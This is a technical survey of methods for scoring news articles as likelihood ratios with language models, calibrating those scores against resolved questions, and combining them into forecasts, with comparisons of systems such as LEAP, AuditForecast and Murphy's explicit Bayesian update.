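Agreement figures can also be misleadingly high or low. In *SimInter* (2026), three people rated support for 105 claims on four levels, and any two raters were within one level of each other 97% to 98% of the time. But about 94% of the claims were at least partly supported, so most ratings fell in the top two levels and near-agreement was almost guaranteed. The raters also differed in strictness. One apparently wanted nearly the same words in the evidence before calling a claim supported, while the other two accepted a paraphrase.

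In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored six qualities of evidence and justifications from 0 to 10, and alpha averaged only 0.157. For one quality it was -0.04, although 92% of the paired scores were within a point of each other. The scores covered a narrow range, which lowers alpha just as it does in a repeat test.

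We can't reasonably expect a model to agree with people more than they agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. In the seven where people agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, people's alpha averaged 0.28, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. These ranges leave out the oldest model, which did worse. So if two careful readers of central bank news agree with an alpha of 0.4, a model that reaches 0.4 with each of them does about as well as a third reader would.

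Readers can give consistent ratings and still be wrong. Wan and colleagues asked experts to rate the credibility of the fabricated evidence in their study. The ratings averaged 3.79 out of 5, with a reliability of 0.88. The evidence was meant to look genuine, so the experts judged its appearance well, but their ratings would have been badly misleading as a measure of its actual worth.

One of two sensible ways to collect ratings of strength is to have people compare items in pairs, as in *IDEA* (2026). Eight annotators passed a qualification test, trained for half an hour and chose which of two conditions gave stronger support for an outcome, or said they were equal. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. A strict rater and a lenient one can agree on which of two articles gives stronger support even if they would score each article differently. But comparisons produce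 only a ranking, so they can't show whether a score of +3 means a ratio of 4.

The other way is to fix the prior. In Ye and colleagues' Forecast-Dojo, the model that judges bundles of articles also rates, from 0 to 3, how far they would move a competent forecaster "from a 50/50 prior". People can be asked the same question if they answer with a probability. Someone who would go from 50% to 75% after reading the jobs report has given it a likelihood ratio of 3. Raters should see neither the outcome nor the model's score, and three raters for each of 50 articles would be a reasonable start.

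### Expert grades in medicine

Medicine, unlike news, has a large stock of evidence that specialists have already graded. Saadat and Fellay (2026), in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, used grades from ClinGen, a public resource in which experts assess whether genetic variants cause disease. The experts record whether laboratory experiments suggest that a variant is damaging or harmless, and grade that evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Saadat and Fellay tested whether two OpenAI models could reproduce these judgements from the papers behind them.

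| | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 93% | 96% |
| Correct direction when the evidence pointed to harmless | 37% | 83% |
| Correct strength (four grades) | 36% | 34% |
| Correct strength, averaged over the four grades | 26% | 28% |

The direction results in the first row are less impressive than they look. Judging by the published figures, about 90% of the papers pointed to damage, so a model that always answered "damaging" would have been right about 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did little better than that and missed most of the evidence for harmlessness. o4-mini could tell evidence for damage from evidence for harmlessness, but it declined to answer in 8% of cases.

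On strength, neither model did much better than guessing, which would score 25% in the last row. Saadat and Fellay attribute this to how geneticists define strength, which depends on whether the experiment had proper controls and whether others had validated the method. Papers often put these details in figures or supplements. The experts' grade may also be based on several papers, while each model was given only one. Experts can also disagree with each other, so some of the grades counted as errors may be reasonable.

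*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports an even worse result for stated grades, using 45,134 clinical claims, of which 20,611 had one of four grades. When asked to state the grade, the typical model was right 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple classifier that used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, was right 47% of the time.

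The data give little support to the idea that the models encode the strength of evidence in their activations but don't state it in their grades. Nearly half of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have scored 49%. Rank correlation with the true grade is a fairer measure, and it was 0.34 for the classifier that read the activations and -0.03 for the stated grades. But a classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim did better than the activation classifier. The activation classifier had mostly learned vocabulary that happened to go with certain grades, and its performance fell to chance when Tayebi Arasteh tested it on a grading system that it had not learned from.

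The claims were also single sentences with no study attached. About 96% of the grades came from an automatic ranking of trial reports by risk of bias, which even a specialist could hardly work out from one sentence. The test is therefore very different from giving a model a full article and asking what it implies.

For news, the most useful lesson is to check direction and strength separately, on a sample with enough evidence for each answer. Direction is probably easier to score than strength for news too, because the earlier comparison on forecasting questions found the same pattern. The accuracy of 34% to 36% doesn't apply to news, because medical grades mostly describe how far to trust a study, which is closer to the credibility field in the example prompt than to a likelihood ratio. The models in both studies are also older or smaller than the best ones now available.

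### Evidence of known weight

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses coin tosses to separate a model's current estimate from the weight of the evidence behind it. Unlike with news, we can calculate exactly how much the evidence from coin tosses should count.

Suppose an observer starts with no view about how biased a coin is. After k heads in n tosses, the observer's probability of heads on the next toss should be (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 32 heads in 64 tosses, that is 0.50. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the estimate should rise to 45/82 = 0.55. If the estimate of 0.50 had instead come from only 20 tosses, the same new tosses should raise it to 0.61. We can therefore use the size of the change to work out how many tosses the earlier evidence counted for.

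Li and colleagues ran this test on nine open-weight models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. When the prompt listed 64 tosses individually, the models treated them as worth 20 to 53 tosses. When it gave only the totals, the models treated them as worth 9 to 151. An ideal observer would treat the two forms as the same evidence. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. The values also depended on the question. The largest model treated the totals as worth 9 tosses when it predicted the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when it gave the probability of heads on the next toss.

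Written reasoning largely solved the problem. Three of the models wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. They then weighted 64 tosses as if there were 58 to 67, whether the tosses were given as totals or as a list. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the 64 tosses close to their full weight in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the list.

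These experiments measure how firmly a model's estimate holds against new evidence, which is a different task from scoring one article. But they show that the form of the evidence can change how much it affects a model's answer, which matters here because news articles nearly always summarise the evidence. The results also support asking the model for its reasoning before the score.

A user can build a similar test with invented articles that state the relevant frequencies. For example, an article could say that jobs reports this weak came before 30 of the bank's last 50 cuts and before 10 of 50 meetings without a cut. The likelihood ratio is again 3, so the score should be +2 or +3. Changing the 10 to 30 makes the ratio 1 and the correct score 0, and changing the 10 to 3 makes the ratio 10 and the correct score +5. A model that gives all three articles +3 is not using the anchors. Passing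 the test shows only that a model can do the arithmetic, because real articles don't state the frequencies and the model has to judge them itself.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, studied features that usually make evidence stronger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered science questions using either a stronger or a weaker passage, both containing the right answer. The stronger passage cited a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, gave more detail, was more recent, or described an experiment instead of a casual observation. The models stated higher confidence with the stronger passages, but they were sometimes less accurate when the passage cited a reputable source or gave more detail.

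A model that scores news could similarly give +4 to a detailed, well-sourced article that has little to do with the question. To test for this, the user can add precise but irrelevant details to the jobs article, such as the number of households in the survey, and check that the score does not change.

Passages unrelated to the question lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.85 to 0.71 and its accuracy from 67% to 53%, though they should have left confidence unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that passages from a different field did less harm than irrelevant ones from the same field. As a neutral article, the guide to the committee's vote is therefore a harder test than the football results. The confidence figures apply to whichever answer the model gave, so if a passage changed the answer, the change in confidence doesn't measure support for any one answer.

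### Changes in human forecasts

When forecasters revise their probabilities after news appears, the revision is an estimate of the weight they gave the news. For example, the traders who moved from 10% to 25% after the jobs report gave it a likelihood ratio of 3.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tests models against revisions of this kind. Each of its 1,613 test cases pairs a news item with a Metaculus question that had at least 100 human forecasts. Six small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave one probability without the news and another with it. The direction of their change (up, down or none) matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases, and the paper describes the size of their changes as heavily underresponsive. When asked directly for the direction, the best model reached 49%, which is still modest with three options. Showing that model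 all the earlier news as well lowered this to 44%.

But the crowd's revisions are a rough standard. Both changes are measured from the day the question opened to the day the news item came out, so the human change can reflect months of other news, while the model was given only a headline or two. The researchers picked each item because it resembled a forecaster's comment, and it may not have caused the crowd's revision. They also converted the crowd's probabilities to a compressed scale, on which a move from 50% to certainty counts as only 0.23, so the comparison of the sizes of the changes is hard to interpret.

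A better check of evidence scores uses events with a precise release time and an actively traded market, and compares prices shortly before and after the release. This works for official statistics and court rulings, but less well for a newspaper feature that repeats what traders already know. Even for a jobs report, the price change measures only how the news differed from what traders expected, so the background in the prompt has to match what they knew just before the release.

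### Why one outcome is not enough

The most independent standard for checking scores is what the bank actually did, but a single decision is almost no evidence of whether a single score is right. Suppose an article gets +3, which means a likelihood ratio of 4. If the probability of a cut was 30% before the article, it is 63% after. Even if the score is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that the bank will not cut.

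Scores that fairly reflect an article often point away from the eventual outcome. Tao and colleagues examined 574 points in time in ForecastGym, and at 122 of them (21%) the evidence pointed against what eventually happened. Those cases accounted for about half of the occasions on which the market was on the wrong side of 50%. Penalising every score that disagreed with the outcome would reward a model for guessing the result instead of reading the article. PROPHET's scores can't be checked against the outcome at all, because they take their sign from it.

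Luck averages out over many questions. If 100 separate questions each had a prior of 30% and an article with a score of +3, about 63 should end in yes if the scores are accurate, compared with about 30 if they are meaningless. A result of 44 would suggest that the articles favoured yes, but less strongly than the scores indicated.

Easier measurements cannot replace this check. Tao and colleagues also measured how many pieces of evidence there were, how much their wording overlapped with the question, and what share of the web pages were new. None had a rank correlation with the forecasts' Brier scores above 0.11 in absolute value.

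### Calibrating scores against outcomes

Calibration uses resolved questions to find out what a point on the scale is really worth. The user fits this equation:

log-odds of yes = prior log-odds + a + b × score

This is a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the coefficient of the prior log-odds fixed at 1. The software finds the values of a and b that make the actual outcomes most probable. Two decibans are 0.46 in natural logarithms, so if a language model's scores followed the example scale exactly, a would be 0 and b would be 0.46.

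Take 300 invented questions, all with a prior of 30%, and one scored article for each:

| Score | Questions | Ended in yes | Forecast from the scale as described | Forecast after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 100 | 44 | 63% | 44% |
| 0 | 100 | 28 | 30% | 28% |
| -3 | 100 | 16 | 10% | 16% |

The fit gives a = -0.10 and b = 0.24. For a score of +3, the calibrated log likelihood ratio is -0.10 + 3 × 0.24 = 0.62, or a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 4. Each point is worth roughly one deciban, half the value stated in the prompt. A direct count gives nearly the same ratio, 1.9, because half of the questions that ended in yes had an article with a score of +3, compared with 26% of those that ended in no. Unlike the direct count, the regression also works when the priors differ.

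With 300 questions, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 0.13 to 0.34, which is enough to show that the scores carry some information and that the model exaggerates. 0 is well inside the interval for a. If a were clearly different from 0, the model could be leaning towards one answer, or the priors could be too high or too low. The equation can't separate these two explanations.

A slope near zero means that the scores added nothing to the prior. There are several possible reasons, and not all of them are the model's fault:

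- The scores measure something else, such as how gloomy an article is.
- The prior already includes the article. If the market price comes from the evening after the jobs report, even a perfect score should have a slope of zero.
- The articles were weak, or their scores so alike that the slope is too uncertain to be useful. A wide confidence interval would reveal this.
- The scores are too noisy. Call noise shrinks the slope roughly in proportion to the reliability, so a true slope of 0.46 becomes 0.23 if single calls have a reliability of 0.50.

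With five calls per article, that last reliability rises to 0.83 and the slope to about 0.38. The user should therefore calibrate with the same number of calls, prompt and model as for the real scores, and recalibrate after a model update. A negative slope usually means a sign is reversed in the prompt or the software. A slope well above 0.46 means the model's scores are too cautious and the user should stretch them.

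The choice of data matters as much as the fitting. The prior must date from just before the article, and the model must not have learned the outcomes in training. Ten articles about the same rate decision share one outcome, so they aren't ten independent tests. The simplest solution is to draw one article at random per question. Picking the article with the highest score would favor scores that are too high by chance and make the slope look too small.

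Finally, the user needs to test a and b on questions that resolved later, because fitted values always suit the data they were fitted to. Suppose there are 150 later questions, again with priors of 30% and 50 articles at each score. The answer turns out to be yes for 21 of the 50 questions at +3, 15 of the 50 at 0 and 8 of the 50 at -3.

| Forecast | Brier score on the later questions |
|---|---|
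| Prior alone | 0.207 |
| Prior plus the raw score | 0.212 |
| Prior plus the calibrated score | 0.196 |

The raw scores move the probabilities in the right direction on average, but too far, which makes the forecasts worse than ignoring the articles. After calibration, the same scores improve the forecasts by 0.011, with a standard error of about 0.008. 150 questions are therefore too few to be confident in the improvement, and halving the standard error would take about 600. Someone who follows only central banks will never have that many decisions, so they would have to pool questions from other subjects and assume that a point of score should shift the probability by about the same amount in each.

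## Combining the scores of several articles into a forecast

Once each article has a score, a user can combine the scores by adding them. The update rule is

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the articles' log likelihood ratios

This is Good's formula for one article, with a term added for each additional article. An article scored "none" adds nothing. When a question has more than two answers, the user multiplies each answer's prior by the probability of the article under that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With the earlier figures, priors of 30% for a cut, 56% for a hold and 14% for a rise become 56%, 42% and 2% after the weak jobs report.

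### How overlapping articles distort the sum

Suppose a user finds three articles. A news agency reports the weak jobs figures, a newspaper reprints that report under its own headline, and a third article reports a jump in inflation. Scored alone, each of the first two has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the third has 1/3. The table gives the sum of their scores in decibans.

| | Reprint removed | Reprint counted |
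|---|---|---|
| Prior (30%) | -3.7 | -3.7 |
| Weak jobs figures | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Reprint | | +4.8 |
| Jump in inflation | -4.8 | -4.8 |
| Total | -3.7 | +1.1 |
| Probability of a cut | 30% | 56% |

The right forecast is 30%, because the jobs figures and the inflation figures cancel each other out. Counting the reprint moves the forecast above 50%, even though each of the three scores is correct on its own.

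Even after copies are removed, reports of different events can overlap. Adding the scores is exact only if the articles are independent whichever answer is true. The January layoffs from the CIL example break this condition because they make a weak jobs report more likely. On their own, the layoffs have a ratio of 3.5 and the report has a ratio of 3, so adding both scores raises the probability of a cut from 30% to 82%. The table in that example gives only 65% when both happen. To someone who already knows about the layoffs, the report adds 0.9 decibans instead of the 4.8 it would add on its own.

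A rough correction is available for a group of similar articles. Shao and colleagues cite a formula for estimates whose errors follow a bell curve and all have the same correlation ρ with one another. In that case, k estimates are worth

k / (1 + (k - 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Three articles with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.9, and ten are worth only 2.7. The formula is approximate for other kinds of evidence, such as the yes-or-no reports in Shao and colleagues' own tests, where the value for three was 1.70.

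If a user keeps one score per source, the choice of score affects the forecast's accuracy. Shao and colleagues calculated the mean squared distance from the correct probability for two ways of choosing. At a correlation of 0.3, the distance was 0.0235 when keeping each source's earliest report and 0.0052 when going with the majority of its reports. For news, the equivalent of the majority rule would be to take the median score of each group of related articles and add it once.

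### Where three systems get the numbers they add

LEAP, AuditForecast and an explicit Bayesian variant of Kevin Murphy's forecaster, all from 2026, add up evidence in this way. They differ in where the prior comes from, how the model outputs the strength of each piece of evidence, and how they handle overlapping evidence.

In LEAP, Chen and colleagues first calculate a prior from past data where a reliable series exists. Otherwise they ask the model for a prior before it sees any evidence, or use a neutral one if the model has no useful base rate. The model then reads each piece of evidence in a separate call and describes in words how strongly the evidence supports or opposes each answer. Fixed code turns the words into numbers. For questions where several answers can be right, "strong support" means that the evidence has an 85% chance of appearing if the answer is true and a 15% chance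 if it is false. That is a likelihood ratio of 5.7, or 7.5 decibans, just under +4 on the example prompt's scale.

LEAP repeats the model call for each item, takes the median log ratio and shrinks it towards zero if the repeats disagree. If four calls give strong support and one gives strong opposition, the median is still strong support, but the item counts for less. In each call, the model also gives a short key for the item's original source. LEAP ignores word order and punctuation in these keys, so "bafta 2026 longlist" and "bafta longlist 2026" match, and it keeps one item per source. It then adds the log ratios to the prior. This last step is arithmetic, so a user can delete an item and recalculate to see exactly how much it moved the forecast.

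Cao and colleagues designed AuditForecast to start from a better prior. The agent picks a quantitative model that suits the question, looks up the inputs and calculates a base probability. It then searches for factors that the base probability leaves out, merges those with a common cause and gives each resulting factor a multiplier on the odds.

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. They stood at $296.71 before trading, and a standard model of daily price movements gave a 23.6% chance, or odds of 0.308. The agent multiplied these odds by 0.85 for weak stock index futures, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly risen above $300 and fallen back, and by 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback. This gave odds of 0.229, or a probability of 19%. The shares closed below $300.

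All three of these multipliers are weaker than one point on the example prompt's scale, where +1 means a ratio of 1.6. Two of them would round to 0 points. When the prior already includes current prices, scoring the remaining news may require a finer scale.

The third system is a variant of the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster from Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The main forecaster searches for up to ten steps. At each step, the model rewrites a probability and a summary of the evidence for and against, so it weighs all the evidence together in words. To test explicit updating, Murphy replayed the same search results and replaced the model's judgement of the probability with the update rule.

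For each batch of results, one call asks the model to assume that the answer is yes and rate from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be. A separate call asks the same for no. The log likelihood ratio is

log((rating under yes + 0.5) / (rating under no + 0.5))

Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 8.5 / 4.5 = 1.9. The added 0.5 prevents a rating of 0 from producing an infinite weight and keeps the ratio between 1/21 and 21. Murphy also tried asking the model for the log ratio directly in one call. The answers were too large and often had the wrong sign, so evidence for yes counted as evidence for no, and the forecasts were worse in every version tested. Separate calls probably help because each call involves only one hypothetical outcome.

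### Adding scores or reading everything at once

The usual alternative is to give the model all the evidence in one prompt and ask for a probability. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to compare the two approaches on a diagnostic subset of 60 tasks, with the same evidence for both. Their Brier scores average the squared errors over each question's options, so they can't be compared with ordinary Brier scores for yes-or-no questions.

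| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior and two forecasts averaged | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without source grouping | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated scoring | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Full LEAP's Brier score is 0.063 better than the single prompt's. Giving the single prompt the same prior accounts for 0.018 of this difference. Scoring the items separately and adding the scores accounts for another 0.030, and repeating the scoring accounts for the last 0.016.

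The set is small, and some of its questions are look-up questions rewritten as multiple choice rather than forecasts. LEAP still did better on the forecasting questions alone (0.214 against 0.284), but GPT-5.4-mini was one of the models that gained most from LEAP. On the full benchmark of 347 tasks, LEAP's Brier score was clearly better with two of the five models, slightly better with a third, almost the same with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and slightly worse with DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.237 against 0.231).

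Murphy's replay had the opposite result. It covered 80 questions and reported a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 - √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50.

| Method | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Explicit update, full search text rated without context | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Explicit update, full search text rated alongside the evidence notes | 64.9 | 0.123 |
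| Explicit update, summarised text rated alongside the notes and earlier summaries | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Holistic forecaster | 70.4 | 0.088 |

The best explicit update improved on the prior by little more than a third as much as the holistic forecaster did. Without context, the ratings added almost nothing to the prior. The best update and the holistic forecaster differ by 0.030 in Brier score, but the paper gives no confidence interval for this gap. An interval for another comparison in the same replay was about 0.04 wide, so 80 questions may be too few to establish the gap's size.

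AuditForecast did well on live questions, but its results are less informative about how to combine evidence. Cao and colleagues tested it on 562 Polymarket questions, where GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.123 with AuditForecast and 0.134 as an ordinary search agent. Using the market price as the forecast scored 0.149. Most of AuditForecast's advantage probably comes from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a price or another value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the multipliers improved this only to 0.094.

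In a closer test of the combining step, the agent weighed its factors in prose instead of multiplying them. Its Brier score worsened from 0.076 to 0.082, which favours multiplying, but with only 37 events the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What could explain the disagreement

LEAP and Murphy's explicit update use the same rule, but one did better than the holistic method it was tested against and the other did worse. Any explanation is partly guesswork because no study has compared the two on the same questions, but their tests differ in at least five ways.

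The priors probably matter most. Without its prior, LEAP also scores worse than the single prompt, at 0.281 against 0.269. Murphy's update started from the market price where there was one and from 50% elsewhere. Starting from 50% is a serious handicap on many of the questions without a market. For example, all the questions about whether a chess player's rating would be at least 1% higher resolved no. A holistic forecast can take into account that such rises are rare, while the explicit update can move away from 50% only on the basis of search results.

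The searches covered news published before the forecast date, and traders had probably seen much of it when they set the market price. Adding the news to that price counts it twice. The same thing happens when a user calibrates scores against a price from after the jobs report.

The baselines also differed in strength. LEAP's baseline made one pass over the collected evidence. The baseline for Murphy's update was a forecaster that had chosen the searches itself and revised its notes after each one, so the evidence in the replay may have favored that forecaster. Gemini 3 Flash produced the typicality ratings, while Murphy's main results for the holistic forecaster use the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a difference between models may explain some of the gap.

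The rated text also differed. LEAP's model rates one passage at a time, while Murphy's rates everything that one search step returned. That text averaged 7,571 characters and could include several articles supporting different answers. Replacing it with a summary of about 800 characters improved the index slightly.

LEAP dealt with dependence between items by grouping sources. This reduced the average number of items per task from 5.1 to 4.4 and improved the Brier score from 0.230 to 0.206, so even a few repeated sources can make a forecast worse. Grouping everything from the same website left 3.7 items and gave a slightly worse Brier score of 0.214. Murphy instead showed the model the earlier evidence and asked it to judge only what the new results added, which is correct in theory but harder for the model.

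Tuning can't explain the disagreement. Murphy chose the best settings for the explicit update on the same 80 questions used to score it, which inflates its score. The update would probably lose by more on new questions. Chen and colleagues fixed LEAP's settings before the final evaluation.

An explicit sum therefore seems worth using when the prior is good, the pieces of evidence are few and distinct, and someone needs to see what each one contributed. The results do not support adding the scores of hundreds of articles to a prior of 50%. A fair test would give both methods the same model, prior and articles.

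### Averaging forecasts instead of adding evidence

Another way to use separate readings is to make one forecast per article and take the average or median. This does not accumulate evidence. If three independent articles each have a ratio of 3 and the prior is 30%, the forecast from each article is 56%, and so is their average or median, but combining the evidence from all three gives 92%.

Averaging can still be better for a model that overreacts to news. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a small model had a Brier score of 0.250 when it read up to ten articles together. The score improved to 0.222 when the model forecast once per article and once without any, and the median was used. With more articles in one prompt, the model's forecasts drifted upwards, although the answer was yes for only 15% of the questions. But the same model scored 0.159 with no news, so the median may have helped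 mainly by limiting the effect of the news. In LEAP's tests, a weighted average of probabilities had a Brier score of 0.239, between the single prompt (0.269) and the sum (0.206).

*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines an explicit sum with a holistic judgement. The software extracts chains of causes from the news, such as layoffs leading to weak spending and then to a rate cut. When two chains on the same side share too many links, it drops the weaker one. It then pools each side separately. For example, two chains for yes with strengths of 0.4 and 0.3 give 1 - 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. It converts the difference between the two sides, in log-odds, into a probability and averages this with the model's own holistic forecast. The chains get more weight in this average when they are numerous, strong and not all on one side. Liu and colleagues report better calibration and accuracy than their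 baselines. The approach is sensible given the conflicting results from LEAP and Murphy, though it has many settings to tune.

### How accurate the individual updates are

Cao and colleagues used AuditForecast's reports to check the individual multipliers behind its forecasts. For stock questions that had already resolved, a language model with web search reconstructed what had happened between the forecast and the outcome, then judged each of GPT-5.4's multipliers. It rated 73% of the directions as correct and 66% of the sizes as well calibrated. Overstated multipliers were much more common than understated ones. The agent had captured 74% of the factors that were supported by information available at the time of the forecast.

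These percentages are only a rough guide, because the judge had access to each question's outcome and may have marked a fair multiplier as wrong when the stock moved the other way. The stocks also moved together, so one missed story can count as many errors. On 22 April, for example, news of a ceasefire involving Iran lifted the whole market, and the agent had listed the ceasefire as a factor in only about half of its forecasts.

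Cao and colleagues also found that the agent had merged factors with a common cause in 43% of the events they evaluated. When they switched off merging for those events, the average number of factors rose from 1.1 to 2.6 and the Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. With merging on, two judge models still flagged double counting, at rates of 5.8% and 8.7%, compared with 12.7% without it. The instruction to merge related factors helps, but a user should still check the list for repeats.

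### What repeated scoring adds to a forecast

Noise from individual calls adds up when scores are summed. If a single call has a standard deviation of 0.89 points, as for the jobs article, the noise in a sum of ten such scores has a standard deviation of 5.7 decibans, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 3.7. Averaging five calls per article reduces this to 2.5 decibans, or a factor of 1.8. The noise grows with the square root of the number of articles, while an error shared by all the articles grows in proportion to the number itself. So the more articles there are, the less repeating calls matters relative to removing shared errors.

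LEAP provides the most direct evidence that repeated scoring improves forecasts. Without repeated scoring, its Brier score rose from 0.206 to 0.222 and its ECE from 0.088 to 0.122. Averaging two whole forecasts, each made with a single prompt, improved the Brier score by only 0.001. Scoring each item repeatedly may help more because LEAP can then give less weight to items on which the calls disagree.

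The size of this benefit is uncertain. With 60 questions, one different outcome can change the ECE by as much as 0.017, so about two different outcomes could account for the whole improvement. The paper lists ten repeats per item, but repetition only doubled the tokens per task, from 5,869 to 11,508, so it is unclear how many repeats produced the gain. LEAP also shrinks the scores when the repeats disagree, which makes the forecasts more cautious and may explain some of the improvement in calibration.

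AuditForecast scores each factor once, and its forecasts were fairly stable. Over five complete runs on 50 questions, the standard deviation of GPT-5.4's probability for a question averaged 0.041. When the same factor came up in several runs, its direction stayed the same in 86% of cases. The sizes varied by about 0.3 decibans, and some multipliers in the Apple example were worth only 0.5 to 1.1 decibans, so repeating the scores could still help with small multipliers.

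### Tempering the sum

Tempering means multiplying the log likelihood ratios by a factor, usually written α, before adding them to the prior:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + α × sum of log likelihood ratios

At α = 1, this is the ordinary rule, and at α = 0 the news has no effect on the forecast. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend such a factor for systems that combine the outputs of several models. They give each source its own α, which is lower if the source is noisy, miscalibrated or dependent on the others, and adjust it as outcomes become known.

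In Murphy's replay, the best α was never above 0.35. It was 0.35 for the most accurate version, 0.05 when the model rated search text without context, and 0 when the model saw the full text of all earlier searches. The table shows the effect on three articles, each with a stated ratio of 4, when the prior is 30%.

| α | What a stated ratio of 4 counts as | Forecast after all three articles |
|---|---|---|
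| 1 | 4.0 | 96% |
| 0.35 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 1.07 | 35% |

A best value of 0.35 means that the model's log ratios should have counted for about a third of their stated size in that setting. Dependence between the pieces of evidence could produce this figure by itself. Under the formula for correlated estimates, ten pieces of evidence with a correlation of 0.2 should each count for 0.36 of the weight they would have alone.

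But dependence alone can't explain an α of 0.05. The forecaster took at most ten steps, and even if all ten had returned copies of one article, the right α would have been 1/10. The ratings without context must have been poor or exaggerated, or the market prices must already have included the news. Dependence shouldn't matter much in the version with an α of 0.35 either, because the model saw the earlier evidence and was told to rate only what was new. Either the model did not fully discount the repeats, or its ratings were too strong for some other reason.

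Extra tempering did not improve LEAP's forecasts. Halving all its log ratios worsened the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.217, and doubling them worsened it to 0.214. LEAP had already weakened its scores by removing repeated sources, shrinking the scores of items on which the calls disagreed, and capping the largest scores. A low α in one system is therefore not a reason to use the same value in another.

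For some tasks, the right factor may even be above 1, because models often move too little when they revise a probability themselves. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model tested changed its beliefs by less than Bayes's theorem requires, though larger models were more consistent with it. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* likewise describes models that fall back on cautious or generic probabilities. However, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) argues that the size of a model's updates does not measure skill on its own, because it also depends on the quality of the starting forecast. For example, a model that starts at 90% on questions that nearly always resolve to yes needs only small updates.

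A user can estimate and test α the same way as the slope for a single article's score, using the sum of the log ratios instead of the score. If the individual scores are already calibrated, α only has to correct for overlap, and also applying a factor such as 0.35 would discount the evidence twice.

The factor also depends on the number of articles. With a correlation of 0.2 between articles, the formula gives a factor of 0.71 for three articles, 0.36 for ten and 0.15 for thirty. A factor fitted on questions with three articles each would therefore give the news nearly five times too much weight on a question with thirty.
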